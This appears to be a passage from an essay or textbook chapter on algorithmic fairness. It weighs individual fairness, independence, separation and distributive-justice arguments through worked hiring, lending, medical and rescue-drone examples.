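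Dwork and colleagues proposed a different requirement, individual fairness, which compares persons instead of group averages. It starts from a distance d(x, y) that expresses how different two applicants are for the task at hand, where 0 means that they are alike. A rule M gives each applicant a chance of an offer. For a yes-or-no decision, the requirement is that for every pair of applicants

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

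Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of an offer. The rule assigns chances because a sharp cut-off would treat two nearly identical people in opposite ways. Someone has to decide how to measure the distance, and Dwork and colleagues suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation, with the measure open to public discussion. They concede that one of the most challenging parts of their proposal is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available.

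"Fairness Through Awareness" also shows when individual fairness guarantees equal selection rates. The answer depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is a heap of earth spread over the different types of applicant, this is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one heap into the other. When no two applicants are more than 1 apart, the Earthmover distance equals the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce, so equal rates are guaranteed only when the distance is zero.

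In the running example, 60% of group a and 30% of group b are qualified. Turning group a's mix into group b's means moving 30% of the group from qualified to unqualified. If the distance between the two types is 1, the Earthmover distance is 0.3 and the selection rates can differ by up to 30 percentage points. If the two types are only 0.5 apart, the limit falls to 15 points. Treating similar people similarly therefore guarantees near-equal selection rates only if the groups are made up of similar people.

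### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the groups are not alike. A lender has two advertisements, one offering better terms than the other. Group S is 10% of the population and group T is the remaining 90%. People's credit scores fall into two clusters that are far apart. The low-scoring cluster contains nine tenths of S and one tenth of T, which are equal numbers of people. The lender shows the better offer to the high-scoring cluster.

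Individual fairness permits this, and it seems reasonable. But a lender hostile to S could replace the weaker advertisement with an offensive one that drives away everyone who sees it. The lender would lose 90% of S and only 10% of T, while still treating similar people alike. Critics of statistical parity identified this form of discrimination, which their own criterion misses but a comparison of rates would reveal.

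Adding parity to individual fairness without any adjustment is too restrictive. If u and q are the chances of seeing the better offer in the low and high clusters, the average chance is 0.9u + 0.1q in S and 0.1u + 0.9q in T. These are equal only if u = q, so the lender would have to ignore credit scores.

Dwork and colleagues therefore keep parity, keep similar treatment inside each group, and relax it between the groups. The procedure for what they call "fair affirmative action" has two steps:

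1. Match each member of S to members of T, spread so that S as a whole covers T evenly. The matching moves people over as little distance as possible and matches similar members of S to similar members of T.
2. Find the best individually fair rule for T alone, counting the effects on the matched members of S as well. Each member of S then gets the average treatment of their matches.

The resulting rule equalises selection rates up to a chosen tolerance and treats similar people similarly within each of the groups S and T. It may treat similar people from different groups more differently than individual fairness allows, but the average excess is no larger than the average distance between the people matched across the groups.

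Dwork and colleagues prefer this to dropping all comparisons between S and T, which would leave the lender free to favour the wrong members of S. They also mention a related approach, changing the distances so that the strongest members of S count as similar to the strongest members of T. One philosophy behind affirmative action supports this, on the grounds that unequal access to resources has left some potential undeveloped. Hiring the best 45 from each group is much the same idea, but it uses rank within the group instead of a distance.

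### Gaming individual fairness

Individual fairness limits how far apart a rule may place two people, but not which of them it ranks higher. Räz proved that this leaves room for manipulation. In one construction, a "folding map" reverses the scores inside an interval, shifts all higher scores down and leaves lower scores alone. If an employer folds the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, an applicant with 0.59 drops to 0.41 and an applicant with 0.51 drops to 0.49. The weaker applicant now ranks higher, but the two are still 0.08 apart and no pair of applicants has moved further apart, so the rule still satisfies individual fairness. If most people in that interval belong to one group, the employer has recreated the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues designed individual fairness to prevent.

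Some choices of distance also make the requirement trivial. If no two applicants have identical data and the distance between any two is set to 1, every rule is individually fair.

Other manipulations preserve the order of applicants but change selection rates. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores above 0.4, and groups a and b each have 100 applicants. Group a has 10 applicants between 0.4 and 0.5 and 40 above 0.5, and group b has 40 between 0.4 and 0.5 and 10 above 0.5. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%. The employer then gives everyone between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of exactly 0.4 and lowers all scores above 0.5 by 0.1. The selection rates fall to 40% for group a and 10% for group b, even though no two applicants' scores are further apart than before and the people hired are still the highest scorers in each group.

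Such attacks work only when the groups have different score distributions and the employer keeps the old cut-off. Räz concludes from them that individual fairness does not ensure statistical parity, which has to be enforced separately. Räz recommends combining individual and group measures, and requiring a rule to preserve the order of applicants where order matters.

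## Is independence unfair because it forbids the perfectly accurate decision?

Choosing the best people within each group prevents careless selection, but it doesn't make equal selection rates compatible with perfect accuracy. If base rates differ between groups, a perfect predictor selects them at different rates, so an employer bound by independence can't use it. Hardt and colleagues call this a serious flaw, because a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome".

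The objection combines two arguments. The first is that independence leads the decision-maker to make more mistakes, which lowers the decision-maker's utility. The second is that qualified people lose a job or a loan because of the group they belong to. These arguments need separate answers, because a loss to an employer does not by itself wrong anyone.

### The accuracy cost in the hiring example

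In the running example, with base rates of 60% and 30%, hiring the best 45 from each group means rejecting 15 qualified people from group a and hiring 15 unqualified people from group b. That makes 30 wrong decisions out of 200, so accuracy falls from the perfect predictor's 100% to 85%.

The employer could also choose a different common rate:

| Selection rate in both groups | People hired | Qualified people rejected (all from group a) | Unqualified people hired (all from group b) | Accuracy |
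|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 30 | 0 | 85% |
| 45% | 90 | 15 | 15 | 85% |
| 60% | 120 | 0 | 30 | 85% |

Accuracy stays the same because each step up from 30% adds one correct decision in group a and one mistake in group b, but the mistakes fall on different people. At 30%, qualified applicants bear all of them. At 60%, every qualified applicant gets an offer, and the employer bears the mistakes, which are 30 unsuitable hires. The argument about individuals therefore depends on places being limited.

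With two groups, the smallest loss of accuracy is the smaller group's share of applicants multiplied by the gap in base rates. Here that is 0.5 × 30 = 15 percentage points. If group b made up 10% of the applicants, the smallest loss would be 3 points, which the employer would achieve by hiring 60% of each group.

Imperfect predictions also make the loss smaller. The equal-error rule hires 56 people from group a and 38 from group b, and 80% of its decisions are correct. If the employer knows only these predictions, then to hire 47 from each group it has to drop nine people at random from its choices in group a and add nine at random from those it would have rejected in group b. Accuracy falls to about 73%, a loss of 7 points instead of 15. Independence therefore reduces accuracy more as predictions improve. Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, see it as an advantage of equalized odds that accurate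 predictors satisfy it more easily.

### The credit-score case study

In the same 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost for a lender that uses FICO scores, which are widely used in the United States to predict creditworthiness. They used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. A person counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people.

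The lender in the study is hypothetical. It makes money on borrowers whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%, so a loan to someone who defaults costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would not. Hardt and colleagues calculated the most profitable cut-offs under five rules:

| Rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None; each group has its own most profitable cut-off | 100% |
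| Race-blind | The same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds (separation) | Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity (independence) | Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Independence cost the lender 30.2% of its maximum profit, more than four times what equal opportunity cost. Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than other non-defaulters under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, but an easier time under independence.

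These figures illustrate how the rules differ, not what a lender would lose today. The scores are more than twenty years old, and Hardt and colleagues chose to measure default on any account because its higher rate showed the difference between their own two criteria more clearly. At the usual cut-off for prime loans, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

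Separation also reduced the lender's profit, to 19.8% below its maximum, because the lender couldn't make full use of its better predictions for some groups. If lost profit counts against independence, it also counts against separation, though less heavily.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) enforced demographic parity on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. As the rule came closer to parity, the advantaged group's selection rate kept falling. The paper calls reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off "levelling down". An alternative method raised the disadvantaged group's rate until it matched the other group's, and then raised both together. Levelling down is therefore only one way to satisfy independence. The employer in the example can likewise choose a common rate of 60% instead of 30% if it has enough places.

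### Does matching the outcome make a decision fair?

When base rates are equal, the perfect predictor satisfies independence, so the objection does not apply. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, describe a fictitious world in which attributes such as race and gender have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal in that world, so independence, separation and sufficiency can all hold at once. Enforcing fairness on a model trained with real data can then improve its performance, if performance is measured as accuracy in the fictitious world. They adjusted data to approximate such a world and report that fairness and performance also went together on American mortgage data.

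This result removes the conflict by changing what counts as a correct prediction. If the gap in the data comes from biased records, the adjusted data may be closer to the truth. But if the gap in repayment is real, even if injustice caused it, a lender that follows the adjusted data will still face the actual defaults. The reply limits the objection to cases where base rates really differ, but doesn't answer it in those cases.

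A more fundamental reply is that the objection assumes what it needs to prove. Hardt and colleagues infer that the perfect predictor isn't discriminatory because it matches the actual outcome. Defenders of independence doubt that matching outcomes is enough for fairness. They may think, for example, that the hypothetical town with 60 and 30 hires is less fair than the one with 45 from each group, although both employers predict perfectly.

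The reply shows that the objection isn't a proof, but it doesn't show that the perfect predictor is unfair. Hardt and colleagues seem right in one sense, since an employer that hires exactly the qualified applicants has not rejected anyone because of their group. The gap in hiring rates may still be objectionable for some other reason, but calling it discrimination by the employer would need a further argument.

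American law on disparate impact takes a position between these two views. It requires a justification for unequal selection rates, but accuracy can provide one. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which left few black employees eligible. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that the Supreme Court found the requirement illegal because it had little relation to job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for success in the job, the gap in eligibility would have been lawful.

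The remark about the perfect predictor also doesn't extend to imperfect predictors, the only kind employers and lenders have, because these can become more accurate by treating people according to their group. Hardt and colleagues themselves describe a case in which a feature, such as an insurance applicant's driving record, is related to group membership only through the outcome. The groups have different base rates, so a score that uses both the driving record and the applicant's group is more accurate than one that uses the record alone. Two applicants from different groups with identical records then get different scores, which Hardt and colleagues say seems to be "profiling".

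They also warn that a violation of their own criterion does not prove unfairness and should prompt further scrutiny. If independence is used in the same way, it is not a problem that a perfect predictor can violate it. An auditor who found a violation would ask why the base rates differ, and might find nothing wrong with the decisions.

### Accuracy for whom, and about what?

The utility argument has a different problem, which is that a decision-maker's profit doesn't measure fairness. In the credit-score study, the race-blind rule kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, yet Hardt and colleagues call its fairness guarantee "quite weak" and recommend criteria that cost the lender 7% or 20% of its profit. Since they accept that fairness may reduce profit, the 30% cost of independence is a reason to ask whether equal rates are worth it, but not evidence that they are unfair.

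This reply works well when the loss is a lender's profit, but less well when mistakes harm other people. If a hospital hires an unqualified surgeon, the patients suffer, and they have their own reason to object.

Accuracy also depends on the outcome someone chose to predict. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) argues that this outcome is always a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but may train a program to find applicants who resemble those it hired before. The program can then predict past hiring accurately but job performance poorly. If 45 people in each group of 100 were qualified, but the records showed 60 in one group and 30 in the other, a rule that matched the records would be at most 85% accurate. Hiring the 45 qualified people from each group would be 100% accurate.

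Cofone therefore rejects the idea of a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A real trade-off requires three things:

- The fairness criterion doesn't itself refer to accuracy.
- The recorded outcome closely tracks what the decision-maker wants to predict.
- The recorded outcome isn't biased.

Independence meets the first condition, so whether it reduces accuracy depends on the data. Cofone's example of a genuine conflict is a program that detects skin cancer from images. A biopsy can reliably establish whether a patient has melanoma, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin. Forcing the program to report cancer at the same rate for lighter- and darker-skinned patients would lead to unnecessary biopsies or missed cancers.

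Cofone considers such cases uncommon, but the argument doesn't establish how common they are. An outcome that is a stand-in isn't necessarily a bad one. Cofone accepts that equal approval rates could increase defaults if a credit model uses reliable financial indicators.

Cofone's first condition is also doubtful. It holds that criteria such as equalized odds can't conflict with accuracy because they are about accuracy, but error rates can be equal without being low. Equalizing them cost the lender in the credit-score study 19.8% of its maximum profit.

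Cofone also draws on research showing that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task while treating groups differently. An employer may therefore be able to reduce a gap with little loss of accuracy by choosing another model. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't answer the original objection, because only one set of decisions matches every outcome. An employer that already has a perfect predictor can't switch to an equally accurate rule with a smaller gap.

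### The complaint of the people rejected

None of these replies addresses the 15 qualified people from group a whom the employer rejects when it hires 45 from each group. Each of them would have been hired if they had belonged to group b, where every qualified applicant gets an offer. They can object that the employer preferred someone less qualified because of that person's group, and this objection doesn't depend on the employer's profits.

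The 15 have a stronger complaint than the 18 qualified people whom the equal-error rule rejects, because the employer could tell that the 15 were qualified. The equal-error rule rejects the 18, 12 from group a and 6 from group b, because the employer's predictions are imperfect. They are unlucky, but the employer did not knowingly pass over them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone, so that people with similar risks are treated similarly. This standard would support the objection to independence, because equalizing selection rates generally requires different cut-offs for different groups. But equal opportunity generally requires them too, and equalized odds usually does. A borrower who is turned down with a score that would have been good enough in another group has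 much the same complaint under those criteria. Independence stands out only when prediction is perfect, because the other criteria then allow an employer to hire exactly the qualified people.

A later version of the paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), makes the stronger claim that enforcing equal rates can harm members of every group. Its example is diabetes screening, with risk estimated from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults. In this data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. Screening is worthwhile when a patient's risk is higher than the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. The paper adopts a recommended cut-off of 1.5%, which means screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans.

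To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2% would miss a test worth having, and white Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would get one that isn't worth having. Everyone whose treatment changes would be worse off in expectation.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions in different groups, no policy that makes the best decision for each person satisfies independence. The theorem also covers equal false positive rates, so separation has the same problem.

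The diabetes example is convincing, but it differs from hiring in two ways. There are enough diabetes tests for everyone who should have one, and a test is bad for people at low enough risk. Jobs are scarce, and most applicants want one whether or not they are well qualified. When an employer equalizes hiring rates by moving from 60 and 30 hires to 45 and 45, 15 more people from group b get jobs, and 15 people from the other group miss out on jobs they would have had.

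Corbett-Davies and colleagues recognise that scarcity matters. They discuss a university that values both academic preparation and diversity but has a limited number of places. A policy is Pareto dominated if another policy does better on at least one of these goals and no worse on the other. They simulated a million applicants, with places for a quarter of them, and found that policies satisfying any of five fairness criteria were Pareto dominated. The university could have admitted a class both more diverse and better prepared.

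Independence was not one of the five, and they state that the general result doesn't apply to it. With two groups, the university can set two cut-offs. The limit on places and the requirement of equal rates together determine both, so there can be a policy that no alternative beats on both goals. They prove that equalized odds, which adds more requirements than two cut-offs can usually satisfy, is typically dominated.

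The hiring example shows that independence can avoid domination. If an employer with 90 jobs hires the best 45 people from each group, 75 of them are qualified. If it hires 46 from group b, only 74 are. It can't hire more people from group b without losing qualified staff, so someone who values both qualified staff and hiring from group b could reasonably choose equal rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues still think such policies often conflict with broader aims.

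Their claim about harm to every group is also less secure in criminal justice. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider decisions about detaining defendants before trial in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They suppose that the best policy is to detain everyone with a risk of at least 25%. Equal detention rates would require a cut-off of 16% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (Their text swaps these two figures, but its discussion and the higher estimated risk of black defendants imply this order.) White defendants with a risk between 16% and 25% would be detained unnecessarily. Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% would go free, which would benefit them greatly, but black communities would be worse off if the additional crimes mostly affected them. Whether black people as a group would lose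 depends on how one weighs the defendants' liberty against the harm to victims.

These replies don't answer the argument about individuals. The utility argument shows only that equal selection rates reduce utility, so Räz's judgement that the case against independence is rather weak fits that argument better. When the records are accurate, places are scarce and an employer knows who is qualified, it owes the people it passes over a reason for preferring less qualified applicants from another group. Equal selection rates are not such a reason by themselves, so the employer would have to show that members of the other group have a claim to the jobs strong enough to outweigh the complaint of those passed over.

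## When are equal selection rates morally owed?

An employer that equalises selection rates could give several reasons to the applicants it rejects as a result. Its records may understate the qualifications of the group whose selection rate it raised. Injustice may have kept members of that group from becoming as well qualified as others. Or everyone may have an equal claim to the jobs, whatever their qualifications. These reasons depend on different facts, and the rejected applicants could reply differently to each.

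### When the records exaggerate a difference

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, introduced the distinction Yeom and Tschantz later used between the qualities a decision-maker cares about and what it can measure. A university may want students who persevere towards a goal, but it can only ask applicants to describe themselves in a survey. An employer that wants people who know the job may count their years of experience. Friedler and colleagues call the qualities the construct space, the measurements the observed space and the resulting decisions the decision space.

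Nobody can observe the construct directly, so a decision-maker has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements are accurate. If two people differ by some amount in the construct, they differ by almost the same amount in the data.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have almost the same distribution of the construct. Formally, the Earthmover distance between any two groups is close to zero.

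One assumption is about the measurements and the other is about the people, so they can both be true or both be false. If both are true, the groups also look alike in the data. If both are false, the groups may differ, but by less than they do in the data.

Measurement errors are a serious problem here when they distort the differences between groups more than the differences within them, and a minor one when they are random and affect everyone alike. Friedler and colleagues call the distortion between groups structural bias, and Hertweck and colleagues call it measurement bias. For example, research on the SAT, an American admissions test, found that some verbal questions work differently for African-American students. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a widely used program for finding patients with high medical needs, which used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need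 and so favoured white patients over black patients.

Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal in the qualities the decision is meant to depend on, a rule that gives them nearly the same distribution of decisions doesn't discriminate, however biased the measurements are. But if the groups differ in those qualities and the data exaggerate the difference, the same rule discriminates against the better qualified group.

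The hiring example shows how much depends on the assumption of equality. Suppose that the employer has 90 jobs and can tell who is better qualified within each group, but that its records, which show 60 qualified applicants in group a and 30 in group b, may be wrong about the size of the gap:

| Share of the recorded gap that is real | Actually qualified (a, b) | Wrong decisions if it hires 60 and 30 | Wrong decisions if it hires 45 and 45 |
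|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60, 30 | 0 | 30 |
| One third | 50, 40 | 20 | 10 |
| None | 45, 45 | 30 | 0 |

If none of the gap is real, the 15 people from group a who lose their offers were not qualified, so they have no complaint. If a third of the gap is real, equal rates are better than following the records, but five qualified people from group a still lose their offers. In this example, equal rates produce fewer mistakes whenever less than half of the recorded gap is real.

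Measurement bias is therefore a reason to correct the records, which leads to equal selection rates only if the groups really are equal. Hertweck and colleagues explain why leaving the bias in place is unjust as well as inefficient. People aren't responsible for the mistakes others make in measuring them, so they shouldn't be disadvantaged by them. And if two people contribute equally, neither deserves better treatment for appearing to contribute more.

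Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may really differ, but a university should treat them as equal because the difference comes from something applicants can't control, such as the quality of their local school. They use one assumption for both readings because the mathematics is the same. But this reading differs morally, because the records are accurate and the applicants the university passes over really are better prepared than those admitted in their place.

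### When injustice produced the difference

Hertweck and colleagues separate the two readings by adding an earlier stage, innate potential. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished people's native endowments from the abilities that they go on to develop. Schools, family income and social expectations affect how much of their potential people realise, and Hertweck and colleagues call this influence "life's bias". A gap between groups can then arise at any of three steps:

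| Step | Example in hiring a salesperson | Name for a gap that arises here |
|---|---|---|
| From potential to ability | One group can't afford to take unpaid internships | Life's bias |
| From ability to measurement | CVs understate one group's skill at selling | Measurement bias |
| From measurement to decision | The employer treats equally good CVs differently | Direct discrimination |

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes a bank whose records show that women repay loans less often than men. Clerks may have been more lenient with men about deadlines and so recorded more late payments for women, which would be measurement bias. Women may also be more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are accurate, and the gap comes from life's bias.

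Binns argues that the bank can justify equal lending rates if it concludes that unjust social structures explain the gap. It could also adjust individual records and then treat similar applicants similarly. A university might decide that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points, and treat a 1500 from that group like a 1600 from another. Binns sees equalizing rates and adjusting records as two ways of acting on the same moral assumption. If the gap came from personal choices instead, the bank could accept it and check only that its predictions are equally well calibrated for women and men.

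Binns adds that rejected applicants with better unadjusted scores can't complain of unfairness unless they dispute the assumption behind the adjustment. This is convincing when the adjustment corrects measurement bias, because the adjusted score is then more accurate. It is less convincing when the groups really do repay at different rates. A man the bank turns down may agree that society treats single mothers unjustly and still ask why he should bear the burden of correcting it, instead of the bank or the state.

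Equal rates also correct the whole gap, so they fit this justification only if injustice caused the whole gap. Binns acknowledges that requiring equal rates means using the difference in base rates as a rough proxy for the level of discrimination. If injustice explains 20 of the 30 percentage points between groups a and b, equal rates overcorrect by 10 points.

It is also unclear who should correct the injustice. Binns regards the responsibility of a particular decision-maker as politically fraught. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* argues that correcting for unequal schooling only when people apply for jobs does little to achieve substantive equality. Hertweck and Heitz report a related argument that past and present injustice does not alone justify enforcing equal rates, because the effects of doing so also matter.

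### Which inequalities are unjust?

Theories of justice disagree about when life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust if those affected aren't responsible for it and institutions could feasibly prevent or redress it. On this view, people no more deserve to benefit from being born talented than from being born rich. Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, but only if social class at birth doesn't influence them and the institutions that produce them give the least advantaged people the best possible prospects. Suppose that two children have equally good homes and schools, and one earns more in later life because of greater natural ability. A luck egalitarian would object to the difference, while Rawls would permit it if the system benefited the least advantaged.

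The two theories often lead to the same conclusions in practice. Hertweck and colleagues think both imply that American society today is very unjust. But the theories can conflict with each other and with common opinion. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if this raises the children's measured intelligence and is more common in some cultures than others. This view contradicts luck egalitarianism, because children don't choose their parents.

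Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's own choices. Hertweck and colleagues doubt, however, that choice alone could explain a gap between whole groups with the same potential. One person may decide to study harder than another, but if most members of one group study harder than most members of another, something probably caused the difference, and individuals aren't responsible for that cause. A luck egalitarian who believes that groups have equal potential will therefore find most gaps between them unjust.

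These ideas suggest that a decision-maker owes groups equal selection rates if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias produced the gap between them. Hertweck and colleagues construct this rule as the most plausible moral version of Friedler and colleagues' argument, then give a counterexample to each half.

### The prenatal therapy case

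Their first example is a painful disorder, present from birth, that greatly shortens life. Every child has the same innate risk, but the risk rises if the mother breathes in pollution during pregnancy. Employers discriminate against women from the green group, so these women are often poor and can't afford to move away from chemical factories. As a result, more children in the green group than in the orange group develop the disorder. The groups have equal potential, and an obvious injustice caused the gap.

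An expensive therapy cures the disorder, but it works only before birth and causes migraines about once a month. For a child who would have the disorder, the cure is well worth the migraines. Doctors use a non-invasive examination that predicts the disorder perfectly, and they treat every affected fetus and no others. They treat a larger share of the green group, so independence fails.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that nobody has even a weak claim against this policy. Every child who would develop the disorder is better off with the therapy, and every other child is better off without it, so any change in the decisions would make someone worse off and no one better off. The argument holds for each child separately, so it doesn't rely on one child's gain outweighing another's loss. An unjust gap between groups with equal potential is therefore not enough to make equal selection rates obligatory.

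A defender of independence can answer that whether people want this therapy, as with diabetes screening, depends on their outcome, because a healthy child has no use for it. On this view, the example limits which decisions independence applies to, but injustice can still justify equal rates in those decisions.

Hertweck and colleagues anticipate this answer and reply that many standard examples have the same feature. A place at a demanding university can harm a student who can't keep up, and parole can harm a prisoner who reoffends and returns with a worse record. Their reply narrows the range further but leaves some cases, so a defender has to make the argument for each good separately. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, for instance, an interview benefits every sufficiently qualified applicant, while a loan benefits people who can repay it and harms those who will default.

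The defender can add that comparing treatment rates is useful even here. An auditor who asked why the green group needed more therapy would discover the pollution. The remedy would be to clean up the factories and leave the doctors' decisions alone.

### The rescue drone case

The other half of the rule implies that equal rates are required only where there is bias or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues challenge this with the example of a flood in a city and its suburbs. An algorithm that sends drones to rescue people from drowning is designed to save as many lives as possible. The city is densely populated, so a drone is more likely to save someone there. Most people in the city belong to the orange group and most in the suburbs to the green group. As a result, an orange person might be ten times as likely to survive as a green person.

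Hertweck and colleagues suppose that the groups in the example live apart only because people have a mild, innate preference for neighbours from their own group. A well-known model by the economist Thomas Schelling shows that such preferences can gradually lead to segregation. The example doesn't depend on injustice, equal potential or biased measurements. Yet everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody should have a lower chance of survival because they live in a thinly populated area. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that fairness requires equal chances of rescue.

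They admit that this example is less robust than the prenatal one, and some numbers show why. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group are stranded and that there is time for 120 flights. A flight to the city saves five people on average, and a flight to the suburbs saves one. For simplicity, everyone in the city is orange and everyone in the suburbs is green:

| Aim | Flights to city, suburbs | Chance of rescue for orange, green | People saved |
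|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 120, 0 | 60%, 0% | 600 |
| At least a 5% chance for each group | 70, 50 | 35%, 5% | 400 |
| Equal chances | 20, 100 | 10%, 10% | 200 |

Giving everyone an equal chance of rescue saves 400 fewer lives. Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to would have a 30% chance of rescue under the first policy and 10% under the last, so they would have good reason to prefer the first. This is a strong argument against full equality, but it doesn't show that the green group has no claim, since sending no drones to the suburbs still seems wrong. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise that saves fewer lives than possible but distributes rescue more evenly. The case therefore supports independence as one consideration among others, which is enough to refute the view that independence matters only where there is bias or injustice.

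The reason for equal rates here applies to individuals before it applies to groups. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi discuss a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Broome, which Sune Holm had used to support some group measures based on predictive performance. They object that in such cases the principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, which those measures don't provide. The same objection applies to independence, because it allows subset targeting. Sending all 100 suburban flights to one district would still give the green group a 10% rescue rate. A large gap between the groups is therefore evidence that individuals had unequal chances, but their chances can be unequal even when the gap is small.

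### Comparing benefits instead of decisions

A general account of when equal rates are owed has to explain why the two cases come out differently. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, provide one by comparing how much the members of each group benefit on average. Anyone who uses their framework has to answer four questions:

1. How much does each combination of decision and outcome benefit or harm the person concerned?
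2. Which groups should the comparison cover?
3. Which features, if any, justify giving some people more than others? Need, merit and responsibility are possible grounds.
4. Which pattern of distribution is just? Equality is one answer, and making the worst-off group as well off as possible is another.

Independence follows from one set of answers. Suppose that the benefit depends only on the decision. Write w₁ for the benefit of getting a favourable decision and w₀ for the benefit of not getting one, with the same values in both groups. If a group's selection rate is s, its average benefit is

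w₁ × s + w₀ × (1 − s) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × s

Subtracting group b's average from group a's gives

gap in average benefit = (w₁ − w₀) × (s(a) − s(b))

If the decision makes any difference to people, w₁ and w₀ are unequal, and the gap in benefit is zero only when the selection rates are equal. If nothing justifies unequal shares, the comparison has to include everyone in each group. If equality is also the right pattern of distribution, the decision-maker owes the groups equal selection rates. By the same equation, halving the gap in selection rates halves the gap in benefit.

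Different answers to the third question lead to the other criteria. If the actual outcome justifies unequal shares, only people with the same outcome need equal treatment, and the result is separation. If a legitimate attribute such as credit history justifies them, the result is conditional statistical parity. Sufficiency follows if people's claims depend on the decision they received and their benefit depends on the outcome. The dispute over the 15 qualified people from group a whom the employer rejects is therefore about whether being qualified gives someone a stronger claim to a job.

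The framework also connects the different grounds for equal rates. Measurement bias matters because only real qualifications, not recorded ones, can justify unequal shares. Unjust background inequality matters because even real qualifications may not justify unequal shares if they reflect injustice. In the drone case, no one has a stronger claim than anyone else, so equal rates can be owed without any history of bias or injustice.

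### What this explains about the two cases

The therapy's benefit depends on the outcome as well as the decision. Suppose being healthy counts as 0, having migraines as −1 and having the untreated disorder as −10. Suppose also that 10% of green children and 4% of orange children would develop the disorder.

| Policy | Treated per 100 (green, orange) | Average benefit, green | Average benefit, orange |
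|---|---|---|---|
| Treat exactly those affected | 10, 4 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Treat 7% of each group | 7, 7 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| Treat 10% of each group | 10, 10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Treating 7% of each group makes both groups worse off and increases the gap in benefit from 0.06 to 0.30, because three green children go untreated. Treating 10% of each equalises the benefit, but only by giving six healthy orange children migraines. The accurate policy is right because equal rates don't reliably equalise benefit in this case, and because equality is the wrong goal if the only way to achieve it is to harm the better-off group. The accurate policy does as well as possible for the worst-off group and harms no one in the other.

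Baumann and colleagues apply the framework to a more complicated example, a new cancer drug whose side effects doctors can't predict with certainty. They measure harm in years of healthy life lost. A patient loses none if treated without side effects, 0.4 if untreated, and 0.8 if treated with side effects. Treatment therefore benefits a patient, on average, only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, which is also the hospital's cut-off. Clinical trials didn't represent patients from a minority group properly, so these patients are more likely to have side effects, and the hospital treats fewer of them.

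Raising the minority's treatment rate to equalize the rates here means treating patients below the cut-off. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects, for example, loses 0.56 years on average with the drug and 0.4 without it. Equal rates are therefore a poor way to act on the moral premise that side effects don't make a person less deserving of a cure, though that premise may be correct.

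In the drone case, by contrast, everyone benefits equally from rescue and nothing justifies unequal shares, so whether equal rates are owed depends only on which pattern of distribution is right. A sufficientarian, who wants every group to reach some minimum, could accept the policy that guarantees each group a 5% chance. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse-off group. With the numbers above, moving a flight to the suburbs saves one more green person but five fewer orange people, so a prioritarian would choose equal chances only if a benefit to the green group counted more than five times as much. Maximizing the worst-off group's chances also leads to equal chances.

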